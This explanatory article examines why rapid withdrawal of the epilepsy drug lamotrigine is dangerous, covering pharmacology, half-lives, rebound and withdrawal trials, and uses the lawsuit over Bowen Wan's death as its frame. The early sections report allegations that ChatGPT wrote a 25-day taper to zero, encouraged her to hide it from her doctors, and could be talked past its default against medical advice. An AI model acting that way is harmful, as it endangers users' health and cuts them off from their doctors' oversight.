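# Why rapid lamotrigine withdrawal is dangerous, as raised by the Bowen Wan case

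## The Wan lawsuit and the medical terms it depends on

People with epilepsy take lamotrigine, first sold as Lamictal, every day to prevent seizures. It is one of the most widely used antiseizure drugs, and like the others it suppresses seizures without curing epilepsy. When someone stops taking it quickly, seizures can return or get worse. Some seizures are dangerous because they may not stop, and some people with epilepsy die suddenly, often in bed, with no cause found at autopsy. Doctors have long tried to measure these risks and how much the speed of withdrawal adds to them.

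Rapid lamotrigine withdrawal reached the news in October 2026 through the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle. Her parents allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT generated a plan that took her from 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to none in about 25 days, and that its replies encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. They allege that the withdrawal contributed to her death in February 2026.

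Reporters have differed over whether 25 days is fast. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) describes the alleged schedule as taking Wan off the drug "slowly" and later speeding up. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) calls it a "rapid taper", a taper being a planned reduction of a dose in steps. Whether the schedule was fast depends on the number of days, what the drug was doing for Wan, and what happens in the body and brain as the drug leaves.

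### The parties, the claims and OpenAI's reply

Bowen Wan was the only child of Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, who live in China and filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 27 October 2026. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, an article by Colliander (2026) for the Swedish business site Realtid, lists the defendants as OpenAI, three related companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the parents are suing personally.

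The parents' claims against OpenAI include negligence through the unlawful practice of medicine and psychology under California law. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* also leads with this accusation. The parents' lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, argues that ChatGPT practised medicine by diagnosing Wan, writing a dose-by-dose schedule and adjusting it when she had seizures.

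The parents also bring claims for product liability and failure to warn, citing OpenAI's own rules for its models. According to Colliander, they argue that the rules make the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a fixed limit, but make the bar on medical advice only a default that a user can persuade the model to override. Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, and her parents allege that this may have made it less likely to refuse medical questions and that OpenAI never warned users of weaker safeguards in Chinese. The allegation about language appears in *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the US Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

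The last main claim is wrongful death, and the medical evidence matters most to this claim. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct was a cause of the death. In a case about stopping a drug, that usually means showing both that stopping it can kill people in this way and that it did so here. Studies of groups of patients provide evidence on the first point. They can make the second more or less likely, but they cannot settle it.

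OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the press that the case was heartbreaking and stressed that it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The model, GPT-4o, left the consumer app on 13 February 2026, a day after the date the parents give for their daughter's death. Pusateri said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and give clearer advice on what to do next, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. His remarks, as reported by 凤凰网 and Colliander, are about the product and don't indicate what OpenAI will argue about the effect of stopping the drug.

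Colliander reports that the Wan case has joined a group of coordinated ChatGPT suits in California, where courts can place related cases before a single judge. Judge Stephen M. Murphy signed the Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) for the earlier suits on 3 February, nine days before Wan's reported date of death. Lawyers on the plaintiffs' side explain in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* that those suits arose from GPT-4o and share questions of law and fact. Coordination affects how the courts handle the steps before trial and is not a judgment on the merits. At the end of October 2026, the parents' allegations remained untested.

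### Her illness and her reason for stopping

Wan came from Jiangsu province in eastern China, studied at Arizona State University and worked on machine learning at Amazon. Doctors diagnosed her epilepsy when she was 14, and she lived with it for about 17 years. Medication kept it manageable for much of that time. Around 2021 the medication began to fail, and she started having seizures nearly every day, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism. She went on disability leave and stayed mostly at home, afraid of having a seizure in public.

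After she switched to lamotrigine, her seizures fell from near-daily to a few a month, and she had been taking it for several years when she asked about reducing it. That fall is probably the most important fact in her history for judging what withdrawal might do, because it shows roughly how many seizures the drug was preventing. But it is a before-and-after comparison in one person, and seizure counts also change for other reasons, so nobody can say exactly how many she would have had without lamotrigine.

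Her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, who directs the regional epilepsy centre at UW Medicine in Seattle, told The New York Times that it would have been malpractice for him to take away a drug that was clearly working. He added that he would not have considered even reducing the dose, given her history.

In November 2025, Wan learned that Amazon would lay her off, and she had until mid-February to find another job if she wanted to remain in the United States. WPXI reported that she was having trouble with her memory and speech and feared it would count against her. She suspected that lamotrigine was the cause. In January 2026, she asked ChatGPT about cutting her dose by a quarter, from 400 mg a day to 300 mg, to help with interviews. ChatGPT provided schedules for lower doses after she asked further questions, according to 凤凰网. On this account, Wan made the first request, which was for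 much less than a complete stop, and the dispute is over how ChatGPT responded.

It is unclear whether Wan was right about the cause of her speech trouble. Lamotrigine can make people dizzy or sleepy, and some patients report slowed thinking. But seizures, and epilepsy itself, can also interrupt speech and leave gaps in memory. Wan's doctors had also prescribed her an antidepressant, which makes the cause harder to identify. If seizures contributed, taking less lamotrigine would probably have made her speech worse, and a patient observing herself from day to day could not easily have told a side effect from a symptom.

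She was also out of reach of help when she died. Her parents could not contact her for two days and asked a friend to enter her apartment on 14 February. They watched by video as the friend found her lying on her bed. If the complaint's date of death, 12 February, is right, she had been dead for about two days. Nobody seems to have seen her last hours, which limits what anyone can now establish about a final seizure.

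### Where the public facts come from

The alleged 25-day plan, the alleged advice to keep it from her doctor and the claim that withdrawal contributed to the death all come from the complaint, which sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove. Plaintiffs choose the facts that help them, and the other side has not yet presented its version in court.

Much of the detail about Wan's conversations with ChatGPT comes from The New York Times, whose reporters reviewed more than 270,000 messages between them. The reporters counted at least 158 occasions on which she voiced concern about reducing her medication, and found that the replies sometimes directed her to medical staff but often did not. The messages have a great advantage over later recollection because they date from the time of the events. However, Wan wrote in Chinese, and English readers see only translations of passages that journalists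 selected. Her description of a strange episode is good evidence that she experienced something, but weaker evidence that it was a seizure, since no doctor examined her during it and no machine recorded her brain activity.

The King County medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Colliander and 凤凰网 both took that finding from the family's law firm, which also reported a low level of lamotrigine in Wan's blood after death. Harrison Dupré wrote that Wan died of a seizure, which is a natural reading, but the diagnosis does not require proof that a seizure took place.

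### Epilepsy, its seizures and its emergencies

A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain, in which large groups of nerve cells fire together. Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures. The International League Against Epilepsy, the professional body whose definitions most researchers use, allows the diagnosis after two unprovoked seizures more than 24 hours apart. A seizure is unprovoked if it had no immediate trigger, such as a fresh head injury or alcohol withdrawal. One unprovoked seizure is enough if the person's risk of another over the next ten years is at least 60%, roughly the risk after two.

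A focal seizure starts in one part of the brain, and its effects depend on which part. The person's hand may twitch, or they may smell something that is not there, lose the ability to speak, or stare without responding and have no memory of it afterwards. An onlooker can easily miss these seizures. In early February 2026, Wan went silent for at least two minutes during a phone call with her father, which the report on 凤凰网 presents as a suspected seizure. A focal seizure that impairs awareness or speech would fit the description, but nobody can confirm one over the phone.

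A tonic-clonic seizure, called "grand mal" in older texts, is the kind most people picture. The person loses consciousness, the muscles stiffen (the tonic phase) and then jerk rhythmically (the clonic phase), and breathing is often disturbed. It usually ends within a few minutes and leaves the person confused or asleep. A focal seizure can spread to both sides of the brain and become tonic-clonic, so a patient whose seizures are normally mild can have a far more dangerous one. A count of seizures is therefore an incomplete measure of harm, because someone whose monthly total stays the same may be in much greater danger if the type has changed.

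Antiseizure medication is any drug that a person takes regularly to prevent seizures. Many older studies call these drugs "anti-epileptic", a term specialists have been abandoning because the drugs suppress seizures but do not remove the underlying epilepsy. A breakthrough seizure is a seizure in a person whose medication had been suppressing them. The term is harder to apply to someone in Wan's position, who expected a few seizures every month, than to a patient who has gone three years without one. For someone in that position, the warning sign would have been seizures that came more often, lasted longer or took a new form.

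Status epilepticus is an emergency in which a seizure does not stop by itself, or seizures follow one another without recovery between them. In 2015 the League defined it by two time points. After the first, a seizure is unlikely to end without treatment, and after the second, it may cause lasting damage, including the death of nerve cells. For tonic-clonic seizures these points are 5 and 30 minutes. For focal seizures with impaired awareness, the League proposed 10 minutes and more than 60, based on more limited evidence. Treatment of a convulsive seizure should therefore begin at 5 minutes, long before injury is likely to begin. Many older studies counted only seizures of 30 minutes or more as status epilepticus, so their totals are not directly comparable with those of recent studies.

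Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) is the sudden death of a person with epilepsy for which an autopsy finds no other cause, such as injury, drowning or poisoning. The death may follow a seizure, but the definition does not require evidence of one. Researchers exclude deaths in status epilepticus only when it is documented. When a person dies alone, there may be no record of how long a seizure lasted, and a pathologist may be unable to tell a 40-minute seizure from a two-minute one. SUDEP is a diagnosis of exclusion, made without identifying the chain of events that stopped the heart or the breathing.

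### Seizure-free and merely improved

Epilepsy is drug-resistant when two suitable drugs, properly used and tolerated, have failed to bring lasting freedom from seizures. The International League Against Epilepsy considers a patient seizure-free after 12 months without a seizure, or after three times the longest gap between seizures before treatment, whichever is longer. Someone whose longest gap was eight months would need to go two years without a seizure. The required period is long because seizures can stop for a while by chance.

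Wan's earlier medication had stopped working, and she still had a few seizures a month on lamotrigine. This pattern suggests drug resistance, but the label is provisional because the public accounts do not give the name or dose of the earlier treatment. They do show that her epilepsy was still active while she was taking 400 mg of lamotrigine a day.

Someone who has been seizure-free for years may have outgrown epilepsy and no longer need the drug. Careful withdrawal is a way to find out. Some of these patients relapse, but many do not. If a patient has improved but still has seizures, the epilepsy persists and the drug is probably suppressing part of it. Withdrawing the drug removes that protection and is unlikely to show that the drug was unnecessary.

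The effects of withdrawal also need to be measured differently in patients who are seizure-free and patients who still have seizures. In seizure-free patients, researchers can count how many have a seizure after stopping the drug. That count isn't useful for a person who has several seizures a month on full treatment, so researchers need to measure how much more frequent the seizures become and whether they become tonic-clonic. Trials of planned withdrawal have mostly enrolled people who had been seizure-free for two years or longer, so their relapse rates are likely to understate the danger for a patient like Wan, even if doctors in the trial reduced the drug at the same pace.

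## How lamotrigine works and what happens as it leaves the body

Lamotrigine works only while it is in the body, and most of it is usually gone within three days of the last tablet. A patient who has improved on the drug but still has seizures then loses its protection. It is less clear whether stopping simply returns the patient to an untreated state or makes the brain temporarily more excitable than it would be without treatment. A slow taper may prevent a temporary increase in excitability, but it can only postpone the loss of protection.

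### What the drug does to a fast-firing nerve cell

Nerve cells send signals by letting sodium in through channels, which are pores in the cell membrane that open when the voltage across it changes. An open channel almost immediately enters an inactivated state, in which it cannot reopen. *Persistent sodium currents in neurons* (Müller, Draguhn and Egorov, 2024) gives a time constant of less than 10 milliseconds for this fast inactivation. Once the cell returns to its resting voltage, the channel recovers and can open again. A cell that fires only occasionally has nearly all its channels ready each time, but during a seizure cells fire in rapid bursts, and many channels have not recovered when the next signal is due.

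Lamotrigine binds mainly to inactivated sodium channels and keeps them inactivated for longer. A cell firing in bursts has more inactivated channels than a quiet cell, so more of the drug binds there, and the cell soon has too few working channels to keep firing as fast. *Development of lacosamide for the treatment of partial-onset seizures* groups lamotrigine with carbamazepine and phenytoin, two older drugs that also act mainly on fast inactivation. In 2023, structural biologists obtained images of lamotrigine bound at two sites inside a human sodium channel, according to *Therapeutic targeting of voltage-gated sodium channel NaV1.7 for cancer metastasis*.

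This selectivity helps explain how people can take lamotrigine for years and still do demanding work, even though it blocks nerve signals. *Lamotrigine Therapy*, a review mostly about bipolar disorder, dismisses the worry that long-term use could impair thinking between seizures. That is probably too strong, because some patients report slowed thinking.

When a signal reaches the end of a nerve cell, the cell releases glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, so fewer signals mean less glutamate. Müller and colleagues note that lamotrigine also blocks calcium currents, which cells need to release glutamate. It does not seem to block NMDA receptors, one type of receptor through which glutamate excites the next cell. That finding comes from rat tissue and appears in the current US label for generic lamotrigine, PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals' *LAMOTRIGINE tablets, for oral use* (2026). The label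 presents the sodium-channel explanation as a proposal, because the evidence comes from laboratory preparations and nobody has confirmed its relevance in patients.

A focal seizure spreads when the cells where it begins make neighbouring cells fire too. Lamotrigine limits rapid firing and glutamate release, which should make it harder for a seizure to spread, so that it stays smaller or ends sooner. Besné, Molefi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual mechanism of anti-seizure medications in controlling seizure activity*, analysed 457 seizures from 28 people who had electrodes inside the brain and whose doctors were reducing their anti-seizure drugs before possible surgery. As the estimated drug levels fell, seizures became more frequent and lasted longer.

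Seventeen of these patients had recorded seizures both on their usual dose and during the taper. In seven of them, the taper brought out new patterns of seizure activity, and in six of the seven these involved additional brain regions. The new patterns were either present or absent and did not build up gradually as the drug level fell. A patient may therefore notice little change through several reductions and then have a much larger seizure after the next one. The patients had drug-resistant epilepsy and took various drugs, often several at once, so the study shows the general effects of antiseizure medication but provides little evidence about lamotrigine in particular.

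Lamotrigine does not repair the scar, malformation or inherited fault that makes part of the brain prone to seizures. Sander (2020) writes in a chapter for Britain's Epilepsy Society that up to 70% of people on treatment eventually become seizure-free, but nobody knows whether their epilepsy has gone or the drug is still controlling it.

### How quickly it leaves the blood

The liver inactivates most lamotrigine by attaching glucuronic acid, a sugar derivative, to it, and the kidneys then pass the product into the urine. In each hour the body removes roughly the same fraction of whatever is left. The half-life is the time in which the amount in the blood falls by half, and the level at any time after the last dose follows from it:

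C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here C₀ is the starting level, t is the number of hours since then and h is the half-life in hours. PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals gives an average half-life of 25.4 hours for 36 healthy volunteers who took repeated doses of lamotrigine and no other medicine. With h rounded to 25, a person who stops abruptly has 2^(−24/25), or about 51%, of the starting level after one day, about 26% after two days and about 14% after three. About 3% remains after five half-lives, which is a little over five days.

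Other medicines can change these figures considerably. Carbamazepine, phenytoin, phenobarbital and primidone are enzyme inducers, so they make the liver clear lamotrigine faster. Valproate, another antiseizure drug, slows this clearance.

| Other antiseizure drug | Half-life | Left after 1 day | Left after 2 days | Left after 3 days | Five half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 hours | 51% | 26% | 14% | 5 days |
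| Enzyme inducer | 14.4 hours | 31% | 10% | 3% | 3 days |
| Valproate | 58.8 hours | 75% | 57% | 43% | 12 days |

The valproate figure is an average from only four patients, who each took a single dose of lamotrigine. The enzyme-inducer figure also comes from single doses. With repeated doses, the half-life in patients taking enzyme inducers was 12.6 hours, which would leave about 7% of the drug after two days.

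Individual half-lives also varied widely among the healthy volunteers on repeated doses, from 11.6 to 61.6 hours. Two days after stopping abruptly, one person could therefore have 6% of the starting level left and another 58%. The average half-life alone is not enough to estimate Wan's blood level on a given day. An estimate would also need a full list of her other medicines, including any contraceptive. Contraceptive pills that contain oestrogen can double the rate at which the body clears lamotrigine, so a woman who starts one can lose about half her blood level without missing a tablet. Pregnancy also lowers levels.

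The percentages describe the amount of drug in the blood, which doesn't translate directly into protection. PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals states that lamotrigine has no established therapeutic range and that doctors should base the dose on the patient's response. A patient with half the usual level may have lost very little protection or nearly all of it.

### What a taper can and cannot do

When a patient moves to a lower dose and stays on it, the blood level falls towards a new steady state, the stable level at which intake and elimination balance. The half-life again determines how fast it falls. Lamotrigine levels rise and fall in proportion to the dose, so a cut from 400 mg a day to 300 mg, the reduction Wan first asked about, should eventually lower the level to 75% of its starting value. With a 25-hour half-life, and ignoring the rise and fall between tablets, it would be at about 88% after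 one day, 82% after two and 76% after five, when the fall is almost complete.

In someone who clears the drug at the average rate, the blood level lags the dose by only a few days, however many weeks the taper lasts. Suppose a patient tapers from 400 mg a day to 100 mg, stays there for a week and then stops. On the last day, the blood level is about a quarter of the original. It falls to 3% of the original in about three days, compared with five for a patient who stops at 400 mg. Both patients have almost no lamotrigine left within a week of the last tablet.

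A taper gives the brain time to adjust, if the brain has adapted to the drug. It also lets problems appear while the patient is still taking some lamotrigine and can go back to the previous dose. To catch problems this way, each step has to last long enough for them to show, which is often much longer than the five days the blood level takes to settle.

If a dose cut doubled a patient's usual three seizures a month to six, and the seizures fell at random, about one week in four would still pass without a seizure. A seizure-free week would therefore be poor evidence that the lower dose was safe. Real seizures often come in clusters, which makes seizure-free weeks even more common.

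Equal cuts in milligrams also remove a growing share of the dose. Going from 400 mg to 300 mg removes a quarter, going from 200 mg to 100 mg removes half, and the last step removes all that is left. Besné and colleagues found all-or-nothing patterns, which suggest that a patient's protection can fail suddenly below some level. If it does, tolerating the early cuts is little evidence that the patient will tolerate the later ones.

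### Loss of protection and rebound

Seizures after stopping a drug have two possible explanations. One is loss of protection, in which the drug was suppressing the seizures and they return when it leaves the body. The other is rebound, in which the brain has adapted to the drug and the adaptation outlasts it, so the brain is temporarily more excitable than if the person had never taken the drug.

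If stopping lamotrigine only removes its protection, seizures should return to their untreated rate and stay there. If stopping also causes a rebound, seizures should rise above that rate for some days or weeks and then subside, and the rebound should be worse when the drug leaves the body quickly. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know how often a patient would have seizures without treatment, and they rarely do.

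Rebound is well established for benzodiazepines, such as clonazepam, and for barbiturates, such as phenobarbital. These drugs strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical. With regular use the brain becomes less responsive to them, and a sudden stop leaves it with too little inhibition. People who have never had epilepsy can have seizures after stopping these drugs, and losing protection against epilepsy cannot explain those seizures. *Adverse effects of antiseizure medications*, a review, accordingly singles out benzodiazepines and barbiturates as needing slower tapers than other antiseizure medications.

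Animal experiments mostly support this. *Early life exposure to clonazepam has both short- and long-term effects* reports that for a week after their last dose of clonazepam, young rats were more sensitive to a chemical that provokes convulsions. Earlier studies in adult rodents had mixed results, but many found a similar temporary effect.

Slow withdrawal may prevent rebound even with these drugs. *Does withdrawal of different antiepileptic drugs have different effects on seizure recurrence?* (1999) reports on a large British trial in which doctors withdrew treatment over six months. It found no evidence of withdrawal seizures from phenobarbital. But only 72 participants were taking phenobarbital or the closely related primidone, some of them stayed on treatment, and the doses were low, so the trial could easily have missed a small rebound effect.

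Lamotrigine works mainly through sodium channels, so the evidence on benzodiazepines and barbiturates does not carry over to it. The most direct human test is *Cortical excitability during prolonged antiepileptic drug treatment and drug withdrawal* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2005), in which twenty healthy volunteers took either lamotrigine or carbamazepine for five weeks and then stopped abruptly. The researchers applied magnetic pulses to the brain area that controls movement and measured how strong a pulse had to be to make a muscle respond. The higher this threshold, the less excitable the brain.

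The threshold rose with the blood level while the volunteers were taking either drug. After they stopped carbamazepine, it stayed high in most of them even when the drug was undetectable in the blood, whereas after lamotrigine it quickly returned to normal. The threshold dropped briefly in two of the ten volunteers on lamotrigine and three of the ten on carbamazepine, and the researchers proposed that this might contribute to withdrawal seizures.

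For most of the lamotrigine group, the effect wore off with the drug, as expected if stopping it only removes its protection. The two exceptions might be brief rebounds or ordinary variation in the measurement, and ten people are too few to tell. In *Cortical excitability and serum concentrations during antiepileptic drug treatment*, an earlier report on the first six volunteers, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2003) described taking measurements 3, 6 and 12 half-lives after the last dose and again after three weeks. They would have missed a short dip between sessions. Results from healthy people who took lamotrigine for five weeks may also be a poor guide to what happens in people with epilepsy who have taken it for several years.

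Doctors also prescribe lamotrigine for bipolar disorder, and PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals reports that two patients with the disorder had seizures shortly after stopping the drug abruptly during its clinical development. If neither had epilepsy, lamotrigine had not been suppressing existing seizures, and rebound becomes a more plausible explanation. But many people with bipolar disorder take other psychiatric drugs that can make seizures more likely. In the controlled trials, stopping abruptly did not increase the number or severity of adverse reactions.

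Some of the animal evidence cited for rebound comes from levetiracetam, an antiseizure drug whose main target differs from lamotrigine's. *Relationship between Delta Rhythm, Seizure Occurrence and Allopregnanolone Hippocampal Levels* describes a marked rebound in epileptic rats after levetiracetam was stopped abruptly. In *Subthreshold Cannabidiol Potentiates Levetiracetam in the Kainic Acid Model*, a 2024 experiment in rats, seizures also rose significantly after researchers removed the pumps that delivered the drug. But that rise was relative to the weeks of treatment, and losing the drug's protection would cause the same rise. Only an increase above the rate before treatment would point to rebound.

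The review *Levetiracetam Mechanisms of Action* defines rebound as any increase in seizures after an abrupt stop, so its definition has the same weakness. By that standard, rebound has occurred in some patients taking levetiracetam, but not in a study of people with drug-resistant focal seizures.

There is more human evidence for loss of protection, most of it from patients whose doctors were reducing a mixture of drugs. In *EEG Spectral Exponents and Visual Chirp Responses Mirror Anti‐Seizure Medication Load*, researchers recorded brain waves from 48 people with drug-resistant focal epilepsy and showed them flickering light. Two markers of excitability shifted as the drug load fell, and the response to the light grew stronger even after adjusting for lost sleep. *Anti-seizure medication tapering correlates with daytime delta band power reduction* reports a related pattern in recordings from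 inside the brain. Slow-wave activity weakened around the point of greatest withdrawal in most patients, and larger reductions in medication came with larger changes. We would expect effects to follow the dose like this if the drugs' suppressive effect were gradually fading.

These recordings do not show a simple increase in brain activity. *An update on the network theory of epilepsy*, a 2026 review, describes researchers' surprise that most of their measures of electrical activity fell after a taper, although they regarded the patients as less stable and more likely to have seizures. These studies also do not rule out rebound, because none could compare a patient during withdrawal with the same patient had they never taken the drug.

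There is good evidence that stopping lamotrigine removes its protection against seizures, while rebound is possible but unproven. In Wan's case, loss of protection could be serious enough without any rebound. If her earlier near-daily seizures had returned, she would have had several times as many as she had on the drug, however slowly she stopped. Rebound matters more to the dispute over the speed of withdrawal, because it would add a further danger to stopping fast. Without rebound, the main fault of a fast schedule is that it leaves too little time to notice the seizures returning and go back to a higher dose.

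### Why a patient cannot simply resume the old dose

Returning to the previous dose is easiest while the patient is still taking some lamotrigine. A person whose seizures worsen after moving from 400 mg to 300 mg can usually return to 400 mg straight away. But PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals recommends that anyone who has been off lamotrigine for more than five half-lives start again at the low dose for new patients and build up slowly. Five half-lives is a little over five days for a person with an average half-life who takes no interacting drugs, and about three days for someone taking an enzyme inducer. Even before then, the case for restarting at a low dose gets stronger as the gap gets longer.

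The reason is that lamotrigine can cause severe rashes, including Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels and the patient may die. About 0.08% to 0.3% of adults who take lamotrigine develop a rash serious enough that they need hospital treatment and must stop the drug, and the rate is higher in children. Starting at too high a dose, increasing the dose too quickly or taking valproate may raise the risk. In October 2025, another risk factor was added to the label's most prominent warning, a gene variant called HLA-B*1502 that is most common in people of Asian descent.

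Nearly all the life-threatening rashes have appeared two to eight weeks after patients started treatment. Someone who has taken lamotrigine for years is well past that period, but the restart rule applies even to patients who tolerated the drug before.

For an adult who takes neither valproate nor an enzyme inducer, the recommended dose is 25 mg a day for two weeks, then 50 mg a day for the next two. After that it can rise by 50 mg a day every one or two weeks. A patient who used to take 400 mg a day would need about 10 to 16 weeks to return to that dose, and would spend the first two weeks on a sixteenth of it. A doctor can prescribe another antiseizure drug to cover the gap, but a patient who has stopped in secret has to choose between weeks of weak protection and raising the dose faster, which increases the risk of a dangerous rash.

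## Randomised trials of stopping or withholding seizure medication

When a patient has a seizure after stopping a drug, nobody can tell from that patient alone whether it would have happened anyway. Randomised trials address this by assigning patients at random to stop or continue, so that the two groups should differ only in their treatment. The trials leave little doubt that antiseizure drugs keep preventing seizures, even in many people who have been well for years. They provide very little evidence on how fast to taper, because few researchers have compared a fast taper with a slow one.

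### Stopping after years without a seizure

Britain's Medical Research Council ran the largest withdrawal trial and published its main results in 1991. Doctors at 40 centres enrolled 1,013 adults and children who had gone at least two years without a seizure. About half stopped treatment, cutting the dose roughly every four weeks over six months. Two years later, 41% of the withdrawal group had had another seizure, compared with 22% of the group meant to stay on treatment, according to *The sense of stopping migraine prophylaxis*, a review that also covers epilepsy.

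Many participants did not follow their assigned treatment. *Variation in seizure risk increases from antiseizure medication withdrawal* (Terman, Slinger and colleagues, 2023) notes that 35% of the continuation group did not stay on treatment and 5% of the withdrawal group never withdrew. An earlier reanalysis, *Reappraisal of the Medical Research Council Antiepileptic Drug Withdrawal Study* (Terman, Wang and colleagues, 2022), corrected for this and estimated 43% for actually stopping against 21% for continuing, close to the original result.

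The researchers also ignored the random assignment and compared people who had withdrawn with people who had not. The gap almost disappeared, at 28% against 24%. Patients at low risk were probably more willing to stop, and their good results hid the harm. Any study that only observes people who chose to stop can understate the harm in the same way.

The results also varied by drug. *Does withdrawal of different antiepileptic drugs have different effects on seizure recurrence?* found that, over a median of five years, continued treatment clearly reduced relapses among people taking phenytoin, valproate or a barbiturate. Continuing carbamazepine did not significantly reduce relapses, because few people relapsed after stopping it. Carbamazepine and phenytoin both act on sodium channels much as lamotrigine does, yet their results differed, so neither is a safe guide to lamotrigine. Few if any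 participants can have been taking lamotrigine, which was then very new.

A smaller Norwegian trial, the Akershus study, was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the staff assessing them knew who was stopping medication. It enrolled 160 adults who had been seizure-free for more than two years on a single drug, which could be lamotrigine or one of four others. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Indications for and consequences of antiepileptic drug withdrawal* (2006), describes weekly pill dispensers in which placebo tablets replaced the drug over 12 weeks, in steps of 20% of the dose.

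Lossius and colleagues reported in *Consequences of antiepileptic drug withdrawal* (2008) that 15% of the withdrawal group and 7% of the others relapsed within a year. They estimated that stopping multiplied the risk by 2.46. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.85 to 7.08, so the result was not statistically significant. The estimated effect was at least as large as in the British trial, but fewer than 20 people relapsed in the first year, too few to measure it precisely. The lack of statistical significance is therefore not evidence that stopping was harmless.

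The Akershus study also bears on Wan's reason for wanting a lower dose, which was her suspicion that the drug was affecting her memory and speech. After withdrawal, the share of patients with normal results on all 15 tests of mental function rose from 11% to 28%, so her suspicion was reasonable. But these patients had no seizures that could have been causing the same problems, and people often do better on a test when they take it again. The patients' quality of life did not change significantly.

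In 2023, Terman and colleagues combined both trials with the clinic records of 464 other patients. The estimated risk of a seizure within a year was 32% after the decision to stop and 13% on continued treatment. Within two years the risks were 43% and 21%, so nearly all of the difference arose in the first year.

The increase in two-year seizure risk from stopping medication ranged from about 7 to about 37 percentage points across patients. In a survey cited by the same paper, American neurologists said they would typically accept a 24% risk of non-convulsive seizures after stopping, and a 15% risk of convulsive ones. Only 18% of the pooled patients had a predicted risk of any seizure below 24%, even though all of them had been seizure-free for at least a year.

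The pooled analysis suggests that stopping medication does more harm to patients at higher risk, but it included no one with active epilepsy, so it can't be used to quantify Wan's risk.

### Fast and slow tapers

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, looked for trials comparing tapers of different lengths. Its review, *Rapid versus slow withdrawal of antiepileptic medicines* (2022), defines a taper of three months or less as rapid and anything longer as slow, so the alleged 25-day plan would be well within the rapid range. Cochrane found two completed trials, with 206 children in total and no adults.

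In one trial, 57 children who had been seizure-free for at least two years tapered their medication over either one month or six. Over 54 months of follow-up, 20 of the 30 children in the one-month group stayed seizure-free, as did 15 of the 27 in the six-month group. In the other trial, with 149 children, the slower taper was associated with a 24% lower risk of relapse after one year, with a confidence interval from a 42% reduction to a 1% increase. At two years, 30 children in the rapid group and 29 in the slow group were seizure-free. The early difference had faded by then, which could be a sign of temporary rebound, but the one-year result is uncertain enough that it could also be chance.

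Cochrane rated the certainty of this evidence as very low and drew no conclusion about the best speed for withdrawing medication. Neither trial provided data on status epilepticus, injuries or deaths, the outcomes that matter most in Wan's case.

The review, whose search ended in November 2021, mentions an unfinished Italian trial in adults, probably the one that Ferlazzo, Giussani and colleagues published in 2022 as *Rapid versus slow withdrawal of antiepileptic monotherapy*. The published trial enrolled 48 people who had been seizure-free for more than two years on one drug. According to *Discontinuation of antiseizure medication in patients with epilepsy*, a German review, the fast group cut the dose by 20% every 15 days and finished in 60 days, while the slow group made the same cuts every 40 days and finished in 160.

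Within a year, one of the 23 people in the fast group relapsed, compared with three of the 25 in the slow group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the fast taper if it raised the risk of relapse by less than 15 percentage points. The confidence interval allowed for an increase of up to 12 points, so the fast taper met that limit. The limit was generous, since stopping treatment at all added only about 19 points in the first year in the pooled analysis. A fast taper could have added more than half that amount on top and still been accepted.

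Nobody in the Italian trial developed status epilepticus, had a seizure-related injury or died. But only 23 people were on the fast taper, so the absence of cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 12%. According to the German review, robust data on taper length in adults are still lacking.

Patients in the Norwegian Akershus trial tapered over 12 weeks and relapsed less often than patients in the British trial, who tapered over six months. However, Terman and colleagues describe the Norwegian patients as unusually low-risk, which could easily explain the difference.

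The one-month taper is the closest of these schedules in length to the alleged plan, but the evidence for it comes from 30 seizure-free children. We can infer almost nothing from their results about whether a fast taper causes more clusters or tonic-clonic seizures than a slow one in an adult with active epilepsy.

### Trials in people who still had seizures

In trials in people with active epilepsy, drug companies instead wanted to show that a new drug worked on its own, as monotherapy. Comparing it with a placebo would leave the placebo group untreated, which French, Temkin and colleagues (2011) explain in *Lamotrigine XR Conversion to Monotherapy* is not appropriate in a life-threatening condition.

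In the 1990s researchers settled on a compromise, the conversion-to-monotherapy trial. Participants added the test drug to their usual one, then withdrew the usual one and continued on the test drug alone. A comparison group went through the same steps but ended up on a treatment that the researchers expected to be weak, either a low dose of valproate or a low dose of the test drug. Participants had to leave if their seizures became clearly worse than before the switch. In the trial by French and colleagues, any one of these changes was enough:

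- the number of seizures in 28 days doubled;
- the highest number of seizures on two consecutive days doubled;
- a new and more severe type of seizure appeared;
- tonic-clonic seizures became significantly longer, or seizures worsened so much that the doctor thought they needed intervention.

Eight earlier trials had used very similar criteria. In their weak-treatment groups, between 75% and 96% of patients met at least one criterion. The pooled estimate was 85% within 112 days of starting to withdraw the old drug. For regulatory purposes, the lower limit expected for another such group was 65.3%. Later trials could compare their results with this figure instead of putting patients on deliberately weak treatment.

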